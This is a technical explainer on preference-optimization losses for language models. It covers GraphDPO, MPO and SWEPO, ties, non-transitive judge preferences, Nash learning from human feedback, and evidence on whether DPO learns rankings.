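The last term is negative when $\varepsilon$ is below $\log 2$ = 0.693, so the winner must have the higher score. In the running example, b's loss of 0.405 guarantees a margin of at least 0.693 over d, which is its actual margin. The loss for a is 0.811, too high for the bound to guarantee that a scores above the items it is preferred to, although a does have the highest score.

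As the loss approaches zero, the margins grow without limit. GraphDPO has a KL penalty that keeps scores finite, but the penalty's weight falls to zero during training. The result is reassuring but isn't specific to GraphDPO, because driving DPO's loss on all pairs to zero would produce the same order.

The losses of a response's superiors push it down. When scores are similar, this push grows with the number of superiors, so the worst responses get the largest corrections. In the running example, d has three superiors and is pushed down by 0.778, while b has one and is pushed down by only 0.222.

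However, the proof counts only the gradient from a response's superiors and omits the response's own local loss. For b, that local loss raises it by 0.333, leaving a net gradient of −0.111. The result is therefore correct for responses at the bottom, which have no local loss, but describes only part of the gradient for the others.

A corollary, that all edges between two classes have equal weight, also needs a condition, which is that responses in the same class have equal scores, as at the start of training. The proof assumes that responses in the same class have the same set of choices, but each response's set includes itself. Suppose two right answers have strengths of 4 and 1, and one wrong answer has a strength of 1. Training then pushes the wrong answer down with a weight of 1/5 on its edge with the stronger right answer and 1/2 on its edge with the weaker one.

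The third result is that GraphDPO pushes a beaten response down in proportion to its strength, so responses with low scores contribute little. Liu and colleagues describe this as protection against noise, and it does limit the effect of a wrong label on a response that the model already considers unlikely. But if a verifier rejects a correct answer because of its formatting, for example, that answer may well have a high score, and GraphDPO then gives it one of the largest downward pushes in its class.

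### Why the loss is not a likelihood

The probabilities in a likelihood must sum to 1 over all possible results. Suppose every judge sees four responses and reports one best, two in the middle and one worst, which allows twelve possible verdicts. If we multiply the local choice probabilities for each verdict and add up the twelve products, the total is 0.75 when all strengths are equal and 0.80 at the running example's strengths. This is a problem because the total depends on the scores; a constant total would do no harm.

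GraphDPO's error comes from treating overlapping contests as independent. In the running example, the product is 4/9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.198, while the exact probability is 0.237. Under Plackett-Luce, a judge who ranks b above d has probably placed d low, which makes it more likely that c also ranks above d. The product leaves out this correlation, so GraphDPO's summed loss is at least as large as the exact loss for any ranked classes.

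This can also bias the estimated strengths. Suppose judges follow the Plackett-Luce model, with strengths of 4, 2, 2 and 1 for four responses, and many report a best response, an unordered middle pair and a worst response. The exact likelihood recovers the true strengths from these reports, but GraphDPO converges to about 4.71, 2.20, 2.20 and 1. Equally weighted pairs come slightly closer, at 4.51, 2.14, 2.14 and 1.

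When judges name only the worst response, each of GraphDPO's local choices has two options, so the method is identical to splitting the verdict into pairs. It therefore has the same bias described in the previous section.

Liu and colleagues call GraphDPO a surrogate, a loss that stands in for one that is harder to compute. They first described it as "consistent", but in their October 2026 revision they say they don't claim this statistical result for general graphs. The bias matters most when many judges give noisy verdicts on the same responses. Their experiments use a verifier that always gives the same verdict on a given response, so the loss has no distribution of judgements to misrepresent.

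### MPO and SWEPO: one set against another

Other methods reduce the order to a single contrast between good and bad responses. SWEPO, introduced by Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *SWEPO*, splits the responses to a prompt at their mean reward. Those above the mean form the preferred set $Y^+$, and those at or below it form the rejected set. A later version of the paper calls the unweighted loss MPO, for Multi-Preference Optimization:

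$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in Y^+} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{\text{all } j} e^{s_j}}.$$

SWEPO multiplies each response's strength by a weight that grows with the distance between its reward and the mean reward, so very good and very bad responses count more than average ones.

Both methods discard the order within each set. In the eight-program example, the mean pass rate is 0.475, so the programs that pass 60 per cent of the tests go in the same set as those that pass every test. This loses six of the 21 preferences. SWEPO's weights partly restore the difference by giving the programs that pass every test more influence.

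The split also handles the running example badly. If we use the win rates from the discussion of LiPO as rewards (0.875, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.125), b and c are exactly at the mean and go into the rejected set with d. MPO then pushes b and c down by 0.222 each and d by only 0.111. This keeps b and c tied and counts their losses to a in full, but it ignores their wins over d.

MPO differs from GraphDPO even when answers are only right or wrong. An example is the earlier case of two right answers with strengths of 4 and 1, and one wrong answer with a strength of 1.

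| Objective | Right, strength 4 | Right, strength 1 | Wrong, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | −0.133 | −0.033 | +0.167 |
| GraphDPO | −0.200 | −0.500 | +0.700 |

MPO requires only that the right answers together outweigh the wrong one, so training mostly raises the answer that is already strong. In GraphDPO, each right answer must beat the wrong one on its own, and training raises the weaker answer more. This may help preserve several ways of solving a problem, though none of the experiments measures that directly.

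Gupta and colleagues tested their methods on UltraFeedback, starting from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B base models that they had fine-tuned on conversations. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the Arena-Hard scores.

| Objective | AlpacaEval, Mistral | AlpacaEval, Llama | Arena-Hard, Mistral | Arena-Hard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6% | 16.9% | 12.7 | 18.5 |
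| MPO, one preferred response against the rest | 15.2% | 17.3% | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4% | 18.4% | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| MPO with weights | 20.3% | 20.1% | 12.8 | 18.5 |

The weighted version gained more than 3 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but almost nothing on Arena-Hard. Using several preferred responses instead of one improved scores on both benchmarks. In a further experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated its own responses, and the gap on AlpacaEval 2 was larger, with 49.0 per cent for MPO and 40.3 for DPO. But that DPO figure came from an earlier paper, so differences in the training data or reward model may explain part of the gap.

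Gupta and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, training on $n$ preferred responses per prompt reduces unwanted bias, such as a preference for longer text, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This supports sampling more responses, but it doesn't favour a set-level loss over GraphDPO or DPO on all pairs, which can use the same responses. A follow-up, *AMPO* (2025), samples many responses but trains on a small subset selected for its expected effect.

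### Results on mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared GraphDPO with these methods on GSM8K's school-level word problems, MATH-500's harder competition problems and APPS's programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small Alibaba reasoning model, for mathematics and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for programming. Each model sampled eight responses to each prompt. They graded mathematics responses as right or wrong and APPS responses by the share of hidden tests passed.

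Some runs also used ground-truth anchoring, which adds a known correct solution to the graph as a dominant node. The weight on this node's local loss starts high (2.5 on GSM8K) and falls to 1 during training. Anchoring lets the policy learn even when all of its own responses fail.

Each GraphDPO figure is the mean of three training runs with different random seeds, followed by the standard deviation. The other figures come from single runs.

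| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 80.89 | 32.80 | 44.22 |
| Supervised training on correct solutions | 84.15 | 54.80 | 59.08 |
| GRPO | 85.37 | 84.20 | 67.83 |
| SPIN (repeated pairwise training) | 87.49 | 70.80 | 59.87 |
| PRO | 88.70 | 83.60 | 68.58 |
| LiPO | 89.23 | 85.60 | 69.32 |
| MPO | 90.22 | 84.20 | 68.23 |
| SWEPO | 91.21 | 85.60 | 66.36 |
| GraphDPO, no anchor | 92.42 ± 0.33 | 87.40 ± 0.20 | 72.93 ± 0.72 |
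| GraphDPO, anchored | 92.75 ± 0.09 | 88.87 ± 0.61 | 73.76 ± 0.19 |

For the revised version, Liu and colleagues repeated the preference-based baselines over several seeds. PRO's mean on GSM8K is 88.82, close to its single-run score. In the table's APPS results, GraphDPO beats LiPO, the strongest baseline, by 3.61 points without the anchor and 4.44 with it.

GraphDPO came first on all three benchmarks even without anchoring, which is the fairer comparison because the preference-based baselines didn't have the extra solutions. Its lead on mathematics is small, at 1.21 points over SWEPO on GSM8K (16 of 1,319 problems) and 1.8 points on MATH-500 (nine of 500). The revised version reports a GSM8K lead over SWEPO of about 14 times the pooled standard deviation, but for the anchored runs, which varied much less than the others. That standard deviation also reflects only variation between training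 runs, and the result might differ on another set of test problems.

The starting accuracy of 32.8 per cent on MATH-500 is surprisingly low for a reasoning model. Training responses were limited to 2,000 tokens, and if the same limit applied in testing, many answers may have been cut off before the model reached a conclusion. Part of every method's improvement could then come from learning to reason more briefly. The comparison between methods would still be valid, but it would measure the ability to solve problems within the token limit rather than mathematical ability in general.

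The APPS scores are not comparable with those in other papers either. Liu and colleagues found that the example inputs and outputs in the problem descriptions were identical to the hidden tests, so a model could have passed by copying the answers. They removed the examples and several types of problem, trained on the remaining 1,644 problems, and tested on 1,000 others.

### How much of the gain comes from the graph?

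The graphs for GSM8K and MATH have at most two layers, right and wrong, however many responses the model samples, so they contain no chain of preferences to preserve. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute their method's lead over MPO and SWEPO on these benchmarks to the separate local loss for each right answer. The gradients for two right answers and one wrong one show how these separate losses could matter.

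Liu and colleagues also compared the method with PRO, training both through the same pipeline with different numbers of rollouts. These are the GSM8K results.

| Rollouts per prompt | PRO | GraphDPO, no anchor | GraphDPO, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.7 | 88.78 | 91.81 |
| 4 | 88.3 | 92.04 | 92.12 |
| 6 | not reported | 92.13 | 92.65 |
| 8 | 88.7 | 92.42 | 92.75 |

GraphDPO leads by 2.08 points with two rollouts, which is more than half of its 3.72-point lead with eight. The graph's depth can't explain the two-rollout lead, because a graph on two responses has at most one edge. When one response is right and the other is wrong, the GraphDPO loss is the same as the Plackett-Luce formula in PRO.

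Ties are a more likely explanation. A model that solves 81 per cent of problems will produce two right or two wrong answers at least 69 per cent of the time. GraphDPO skips those pairs, whereas PRO requires a strict order and so ranks one tied answer above the other. If PRO differs from GraphDPO only in lacking the graph, as Liu and colleagues describe it, then GraphDPO's early lead comes from skipping ties. Ordinary DPO gets the same benefit when developers discard tied pairs. The lead grows by 1.66 points with four rollouts and then stays level, so larger groups may also help, though this comparison uses only one seed.

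Anchoring added 3.03 points with two rollouts but only 0.33 with eight. It also added 1.47 points on MATH-500 and 0.83 on APPS. Liu and colleagues gave PRO the same correct solutions, but it scored 88.3 per cent with them and 88.7 without. They ran this test only with eight rollouts, where anchoring hardly helped GraphDPO either. The unanchored GraphDPO runs are better evidence that the anchor does not account for all of GraphDPO's lead.

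APPS is the only benchmark on which the graph can have more than two layers. Every problem allows at least three different pass rates, and the median problem allows eleven. But on 400 test problems, only 17.8 per cent of the model's groups of eight programs had three or more layers. In 53 per cent of groups, all eight programs had the same pass rate, so the graph had no edges.

Liu and colleagues report that GraphDPO's improvement over the untrained model rises with the number of layers:

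| Layers | Improvement in pass rate | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +16.8 points | 329 |
| 3 | +25.9 points | 58 |
| 4 or more | +36.2 points | 13 |

They take this as evidence that the layers themselves help, but there are several reasons to doubt it. The last group has only 13 problems. The three groups add up to all 400 problems, but fewer than half of the problems had two layers, so the first group must include about 212 with a single layer. Some of those may be problems that the model always solves, which leaves no room for improvement, or never solves. Problems with many pass rates are, by definition, problems the model partly solves, and any training method might improve those most. The published breakdown compares GraphDPO only with the untrained model. Isolating the effect of the layers would require the same breakdown for PRO, LiPO or a version of GraphDPO that uses only two classes.

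### Programs that pass different tests

Liu and colleagues argue that a graph suits programming because responses may pass different subsets of the tests. But their graph uses only the pass rate, so a program that passes three of five tests ranks above one that passes two, even if the second passes both tests that the first fails. If the tests each program passes were unrelated, the first program would pass everything the second passes only three times in ten. Results on real tests are correlated, so the true share is higher, but some edges will still favor a program that fails a test the other passes.

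In the earlier example of programs P, Q and R, pass rates tie Q and R below P. GraphDPO therefore starts by pushing each of them down by 1/3, although R passes a test that P fails. A graph with only the supported edge, from P to Q, would leave R out of the loss. The result would be the Bradley-Terry loss for P over Q, which is also the exact likelihood here.

GraphDPO's general formula can therefore represent these programs correctly, but nobody appears to have trained a model with it on such a graph. Liu and colleagues chose to build their graph from ranked classes, and they acknowledge that classes may suit sparse or incomplete comparisons less well. In the closest experiment, POLPO, Yamashita and colleagues compare the sets of tests directly and use the exact likelihood. Both teams trained on APPS, but their set-ups differ too much to compare the results.

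The GraphDPO experiments also didn't test human preferences. All three used automatic verifiers, whose verdicts never contradict each other. Human votes would produce missing comparisons, doubtful ties and sometimes cycles.

### When an absent edge loses information

Leaving out an edge is right for a pair that nobody compared, and it creates no false preference between tied responses. But GraphDPO has no term that uses the evidence from a real tie.

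GraphDPO's other terms make up for part of this. Suppose that b and c in the running example drift apart to strengths of 4 and 1, while a stays at 4 and d at 1. GraphDPO then lowers b, with a gradient of +0.2, and raises c, with a gradient of −0.4. The comparison with a pushes b down more than c because b is stronger, and the comparison with d pushes c up more than b because c is weaker. Tied responses therefore tend to move back together whenever another response ranks above or below them.

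When all the responses in a group tie, GraphDPO's gradient is zero, so nothing pulls their strengths together. A Rao-Kupper term with $\nu$ = 3 would pull two tied responses with strengths of 4 and 1 towards each other with a gradient of magnitude 0.495. Groups in which every response ties are common. A model that solves 81 per cent of problems on average will get all eight answers right on at least 18 per cent of them, and at 92 per cent the share is at least half. GraphDPO therefore learns from fewer problems as training succeeds. Chen and colleagues used ties between right answers to keep DPO from damaging performance on problems that the model could already solve, and GraphDPO lacks that protection.

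If a developer uses a reference solution as the anchor and places it above every rollout, including the correct ones, the graph contains a preference that did not come from the verifier. Training would then move the policy towards the style of the reference solutions even when its own answers are right.

Developers who know which pairs are real ties could add a tie term for those pairs and leave incomparable pairs without an edge. The tie term is easy to combine with the graph objective because both depend only on differences between DPO scores. There seems to be no published test of this combination.

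### Replications and related methods

GraphDPO was first published in May 2026, and no other team seems to have replicated its results, which come from experiments with two models of four billion parameters each.

Several related methods use more than two responses without training on a partial order. *TPO* starts from a tree of reasoning steps, in which one prompt branches into many partial solutions, but converts the tree into a ranked list before computing the loss. *DGPO* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of responses. *Taming the Judge* (2025) builds a preference graph to remove contradictions from the judgements before training, and *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* does the same when comparing finished models. GraphDPO needs such a step whenever the judgements contain a cycle, because its loss assumes an acyclic graph.

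## What if preferences are not transitive?

Every objective that gives each response a single score assumes that preferences are transitive, and so does a partial order. Neither can represent a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, but real judgements sometimes contain cycles. A cycle may be an error that a transitive model should average out, or it may come from a disagreement that the model cannot represent.

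### Cycles in labels and in probabilities

Labels can form a cycle even when the underlying preferences are transitive. Suppose a different judge votes on each pair of a, b and d in the running example, where the strengths are 4, 2 and 1. The judges prefer a to b, b to d and d to a with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 0.089. The opposite cycle has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, which is also 0.089. About 18 per cent of these sets of three votes contain a cycle, although the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the three responses are equally strong, each vote is a coin toss and the figure is 25 per cent.

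A better test of transitivity uses the probabilities behind the labels. Let $p_{ab}$ be the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers a to b, and suppose that $p_{ab}$ and $p_{bc}$ are both at least 1/2. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires $p_{ac}$ to be at least 1/2 too, so that majority preferences form no cycle. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires more:

$$p_{ac} \ge \max(p_{ab},\, p_{bc}).$$

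The Bradley-Terry model always meets the strong condition because its margins, measured in log-odds, are additive. In the running example, a beats b two times in three and b beats d two times in three, so a beats d four times in five.

### How consistent judges produce a cycle

Three equally large groups of judges rank three new responses, also called a, b and c. The first group ranks them a > b > c, the second b > c > a, and the third c > a > b. Every judge is consistent, but the first and third groups prefer a to b, the first and second prefer b to c, and the second and third prefer c to a. Each of these three preferences has probability 2/3, which violates even the weak condition. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785.

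Bradley-Terry gives all three responses the same score, because each wins as often as it loses. The model's average loss is log 2 = 0.693 per comparison, while a model that predicted the true probability of 2/3 for each pair would reach 0.637. None of these judges thinks that any two responses are equally good, but the fitted margin is zero, as it would be for a tie. A DPO policy trained on this data leaves the relative probabilities of the three responses the same as in the reference policy.

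The fitted scores also depend on which pairs the developer collects. If nobody compares a with c, Bradley-Terry predicts odds of 4 to 1 for a over c from the other two pairs, but the judges prefer c to a by 2 to 1.

Unequal groups can break strong transitivity without creating a cycle. If the groups make up 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the judges, a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.8, but a beats c with probability only 0.6. The majority order is a, b, c, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three probabilities.

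### How often do judges produce cycles?

Several teams have measured cycles in the verdicts of language models acting as judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took instructions from AlpacaEval and compared the answers of three models at a time. They showed each pair to the judge in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the results. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* drew a preference graph for ten responses to each problem in MATH and each programming problem in HumanEval. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, also used AlpacaEval and counted a pair as tied when the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

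| Source | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | triples with a cycle | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | triples with a cycle | 20.9–22.9% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | testable triples with a cycle | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | testable triples with a cycle | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | testable triples with a cycle | 15.3% |
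| *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation* | GPT-4o | problems with any cycle | 64% (HumanEval), 38% (MATH) |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | responses in a cyclic group | 68.0% |

These rates measure different things. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. *LFQA-HP-1M* excludes a triple as untestable if one answer has already won both of its comparisons, since the third verdict could not complete a cycle. This exclusion raises its rate. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so if cycles occurred independently, a rate of less than 1 per cent per triple could produce at least one cycle in 64 per cent of problems.

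The highest figure, from Yu and colleagues, also includes cases without a true cycle. They draw a tie as two edges, one in each direction, and count a response as non-transitive if it can reach another response and be reached from it, unless all the pairs in the group are tied. In the running example, the judge who can only see margins larger than 0.8 prefers a to d and ties every other pair. The rule would count all four responses as non-transitive, even though they have a consistent order.

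None of these figures is for human judges, and most human preference data could not reveal a cycle. A cycle needs at least three responses, but a Chatbot Arena vote covers only two, and InstructGPT's rankings cannot contain one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that psychologists have long disputed whether individuals have non-transitive preferences, and adds that a population can have them even if no individual does.

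### Removing edges

The simplest response is to repair the data. PGED, the method in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation*, adds up the preference graphs of several judges and removes edges until no cycle remains. It tries to minimize the total weight of the removed edges, so that it discards the weakest preferences.

Finding the best set of edges is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large graph. PGED therefore builds an order greedily:

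1. Put responses that beat nothing at the end of the order.
2. Put responses that nothing beats at the beginning.
3. If there are neither, take the response whose wins most outweigh its losses and place it next from the top.
4. Repeat until no responses remain, then delete every edge that points against the order.

For ten responses, a developer could instead find the exact optimum by working through the 1,024 subsets, much as POLPO does for its likelihood.

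The paper proves that this approach recovers the true order with high probability, given enough judges who err independently and are each right more often than wrong. The proof assumes that a transitive order exists, so it can't show that removing cycles is right. The bound is also loose. For a total order of ten responses and judges who are right about each pair 80 per cent of the time, it requires 167 judges to guarantee 95 per cent confidence, while the main experiments used three.

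In those experiments, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question and three smaller models chose the best. Across five benchmarks, the average score was 56.98 with edge removal and 54.87 without it. An earlier version of the paper, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reported 56.05 with removal and the same 54.87 without, a gain about half as large. With a single larger judge, Qwen2-72B, removing edges raised the average from 53.07 to 55.02.

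The gains were smaller when Hu and colleagues trained a model on the chosen answers. They selected one of eight responses per prompt and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the selected responses. A reward model gave the fine-tuned model an average score of 67.17, compared with 66.65 for a model trained on the longest responses. This was ordinary supervised training, so it does not test whether a repaired graph improves a preference objective.

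The drawback is clearest in the three-group example, where all three edges are equally strong, so PGED's choice of which one to delete is arbitrary. If it deletes c over a, the remaining order a, b, c puts a above c, although two thirds of the judges prefer c to a. Yu and colleagues' method, ELSPR, instead ranks the responses in a cyclic group by their number of wins. Each response here has one win, so all three tie, and ELSPR discards all three comparisons because each conflicts with a tie. This avoids a false preference but loses the evidence of disagreement. Pairwise DPO can also keep all three comparisons, since its three corrections cancel when the scores are equal.

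### Scoring pairs instead of responses

A second approach changes the preference model. The most general version is a function that takes both responses and returns the probability that the first is preferred. It doesn't need a separate score for each response and can represent any cycle.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses a cheaper version, which gives each response a vector, or list of numbers, and computes each comparison from two vectors. The simplest such formula uses two numbers per response, $u$ and $v$:

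$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(u_1 v_2 - v_1 u_2).$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the two probabilities still add up to one. If $v$ is 1 for every response, the expression becomes $u_1 - u_2$ and the model is Bradley-Terry. If we instead place a, b and c evenly around a circle of radius 0.895, each beats the next with probability 2/3, and the loss reaches 0.637.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, and reported that the vectors captured cyclic preferences that a single score could not. The vectors were certain to have some advantage on this test, because a strict order can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part is zero in the three-group example, and the cyclic part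 is zero in the running example.

This flexibility makes missing comparisons harder to infer. Under Bradley-Terry, seven independent score differences determine the probabilities for all 28 pairs of eight responses, but a general model could give each pair any probability. A language model that reads two responses at once must also run on all 28 pairs, whereas one that represents each response as a vector needs only eight runs.

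Munos and colleagues argue that a pairwise model depends less than a reward model on which responses appear in the training data, since it doesn't have to compress many comparisons into one score. Their argument assumes unlimited data. In practice, a preference model trained on the initial policy's responses often does poorly on unfamiliar ones, according to *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024).

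### Nash learning from human feedback

A pairwise model says which of two responses would win but gives no score to maximise. Munos and colleagues therefore look for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

This is a game in which two players each choose a policy and want its responses to win. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing policy. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, according to the preference model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls this solution a von Neumann winner.

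In the three-group example, the solution gives each response a probability of one third, and any single response wins half its contests against this policy. Suppose the first group grows to 34 per cent and the others shrink to 33 per cent each. Bradley-Terry now scores *a* slightly above the rest, and a policy that only maximised this score would always choose *a*, even though 66 per cent of judges prefer *c* to *a*. The Nash policy barely changes, giving *a* and *c* 34 per cent each and *b* 32 per cent. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that their method serves divided populations better.

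The contrast is weaker with the usual KL penalty. The Bradley-Terry scores in this example differ by only about 0.013 from one response to the next, so with $\beta$ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the penalised policy would choose response a just 38 per cent of the time.

During training, Munos and colleagues sample one response from the current policy and another from a mixture of the current and initial policies. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first response wins. Many methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the solution, which would require storing many copies of a language model. With their algorithm, Nash-MD, the latest policy itself converges to the solution. They prove this convergence for policies stored as a table of probabilities and use an approximation for language models. They also add a KL penalty,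 and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the penalised game has exactly one solution.

Nash learning does not always preserve diversity. If 51 per cent of judges prefer one of two responses, the unpenalised Nash policy always gives that response. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study models that offer several responses and let the user pick a favourite. Extra samples from the Nash policy would all be the same response, so they would not help the other 49 per cent. Cai and Zheng prove that a different game with more players gives a policy whose $k$ samples win at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time against any policy that offers one response, which is 75 per cent for three samples.

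### A separate ranking for each group

The approaches above work with pooled preferences, while mixture models, described earlier, are designed to recover the groups behind them. In the three-group example, a single Plackett-Luce model gives each of the three rankings a probability of 1/6, for a loss of 1.79. A mixture with one component per group can bring each probability close to 1/3 and the loss close to 1.10.

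Pairwise votes may not be enough to recover the groups, as Zhao and Xia proved for mixtures of two. Munos and colleagues describe a population with three equally common types of judge. Each type has a firm preference on one pair and is indifferent on the other two. Combined, their preferences also produce a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 2/3. With only three responses, pairwise votes can't distinguish these mostly indifferent judges from three groups with firm and conflicting rankings, but complete rankings could.

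Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) collected more comparisons for *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, using four wordings and both orders. The tasks were to choose which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers then fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with some random guessing. In most cases, the mixtures predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model did. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

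They also fitted human answers to the car dilemmas and found three components. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, favours children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with 26 per cent, favours doctors and executives, and the remaining 15 per cent resembles neither. Combining these answers into a single ranking would hide the moral disagreement between them.

But a component does not always represent a set of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B's largest component ranked Denver 41st of the 50 cities, and two smaller ones ranked it third. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, so all three components were wrong. The method also has trouble telling separate rankings from errors correlated across items, and in simulations it became less reliable with five components.

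A developer who identifies the groups still has to decide whose preferences the model should follow. Training one policy per group requires knowing which group a user belongs to, and averaging the groups' scores produces a single transitive ranking again.

### Noise or structure?

Much of the evidence from model judges suggests that cycles are noise. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, when judging three models, produced cycles on 8.5 per cent of instructions if the models were close in quality and 4.0 per cent if they were far apart. After averaging over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. Their ranking also correlated better with Chatbot Arena's when they fitted Bradley-Terry to comparisons between all the models (96.4 per cent) than when they compared each model with one fixed opponent (95.0 per cent). However, averaging over prompts may hide real cycles on individual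 prompts, and preference training works prompt by prompt.

The published version of *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares human agreement on the comparisons its filter discards and those it keeps. Human annotators agreed with each other on 34.4 per cent of the discarded comparisons and 52.6 per cent of the kept ones. The judge agreed with people on 51.2 per cent of the discarded comparisons and 80.6 per cent of the kept ones. Low agreement between people can also come from real division, but in the three-group example a judge that followed the majority would still agree with two thirds of people, so 51.2 per cent looks more like guessing. In the 2025 version, removing these comparisons raised the trained judge's agreement with people by only 0.6 percentage points.

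Chawla and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for structure. They tested whether any single ranking with independent noise could explain the models' choices, and rejected that explanation in nearly all cases. The result held when they fixed the wording and the order of the items. But their test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which can occur without any cycle, as with the groups of 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The Denver example also shows that a stable pattern may be a mistake. A transitive model should smooth over that mistake, but not the disagreement about whom to protect.

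Repeated judgements can help separate these cases. Under Bradley-Terry, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely (0.089 each in the running example). But if three judges drawn at random from the three groups each vote on a different pair, the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a has probability 8/27, and its reverse only 1/27. Seeing one direction far more often is therefore evidence against pure noise. If the dataset also records who made each judgement, the developer can check whether individuals are consistent, which would point to disagreement between people. Neither check is possible if the dataset has only one anonymous vote per pair.

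## Do trained models reproduce the order in the data?

Developers use preference training to teach a model the judges' order. The most direct check is *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the trained policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

Guo and colleagues found that models ordered about 76 per cent of clear pairs correctly by DPO score. This accuracy can differ from ranking accuracy because a DPO score reflects only how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Suppose responses a and b have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 under the reference policy, and training changes these to 0.15 and 0.25. Response a now has the higher DPO score, but the policy is still more likely to write b.

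### Accuracy before and after training

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested 14 open models, four of which had gone through preference training, on 1,000 examples from each of six datasets. Accuracy was usually below 60 per cent. Many models scored above 90 per cent on one synthetic dataset, but models without preference training did about as well there.

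The next table gives results, excluding ties, on AlpacaFarm's validation set, where four people judged each pair. "Before" means the supervised version for Zephyr and Tülu 2, and the pretrained version for Llama 2 and Gemma.

| Model (7B) | Per token, before | Per token, after | Whole response, before | Whole response, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 54.5% | 54.3% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Tülu 2 | 53.2% | 53.4% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
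| Llama 2 | 53.0% | 53.4% | 42.1% | 40.2% |
| Gemma | 53.6% | 55.6% | 40.4% | 39.1% |

The whole-response figures are below one half largely because people tend to prefer longer responses, and each extra token lowers a response's probability. Averaging over tokens removes most of this effect, but models don't generate responses according to their average probability per token.

For prompts with more than two responses, the researchers counted a ranking as correct only if the whole order matched. On UltraFeedback's lists of four, the best model's ranking matched 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent (1 in 24) for random guessing. Exact matching is a poor measure for tied data because, in the running example, a policy would have to put b and c in whichever order the dataset happened to list them to be counted as correct.

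The paper's separate rule for tied pairs requires the two responses to have nearly equal likelihoods. A policy trained with DPO-RK or DPO-D could fit a tie perfectly and still fail this test, because a zero margin preserves the reference policy's relative probabilities.

### Why DPO seldom reverses a wrong order

Chen, Malladi and colleagues also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked individual pairs. In the Pythia run they describe, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the wrongly ranked pairs when the held-out loss reached its minimum. Most of the fall in the loss came from wider margins on pairs the reference policy already ranked correctly.

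They trace this to the reference policy. Let $c = \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the reference policy favours the losing response. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly only if its DPO margin is at least $\beta c$, so the loss on the pair must satisfy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

In DPO, every pair starts with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693. DPO weights each pair's update by its margin alone, so at first it gives no extra weight to pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly. Suppose two responses have 100 tokens each, and the reference policy gives the losing response a log-probability that is higher by 0.1 per token. The total gap $c$ is then 10, and at $\beta$ = 0.1 the loss must fall to 0.313 before the order changes. If $c$ is 50, the loss must fall to 0.007.

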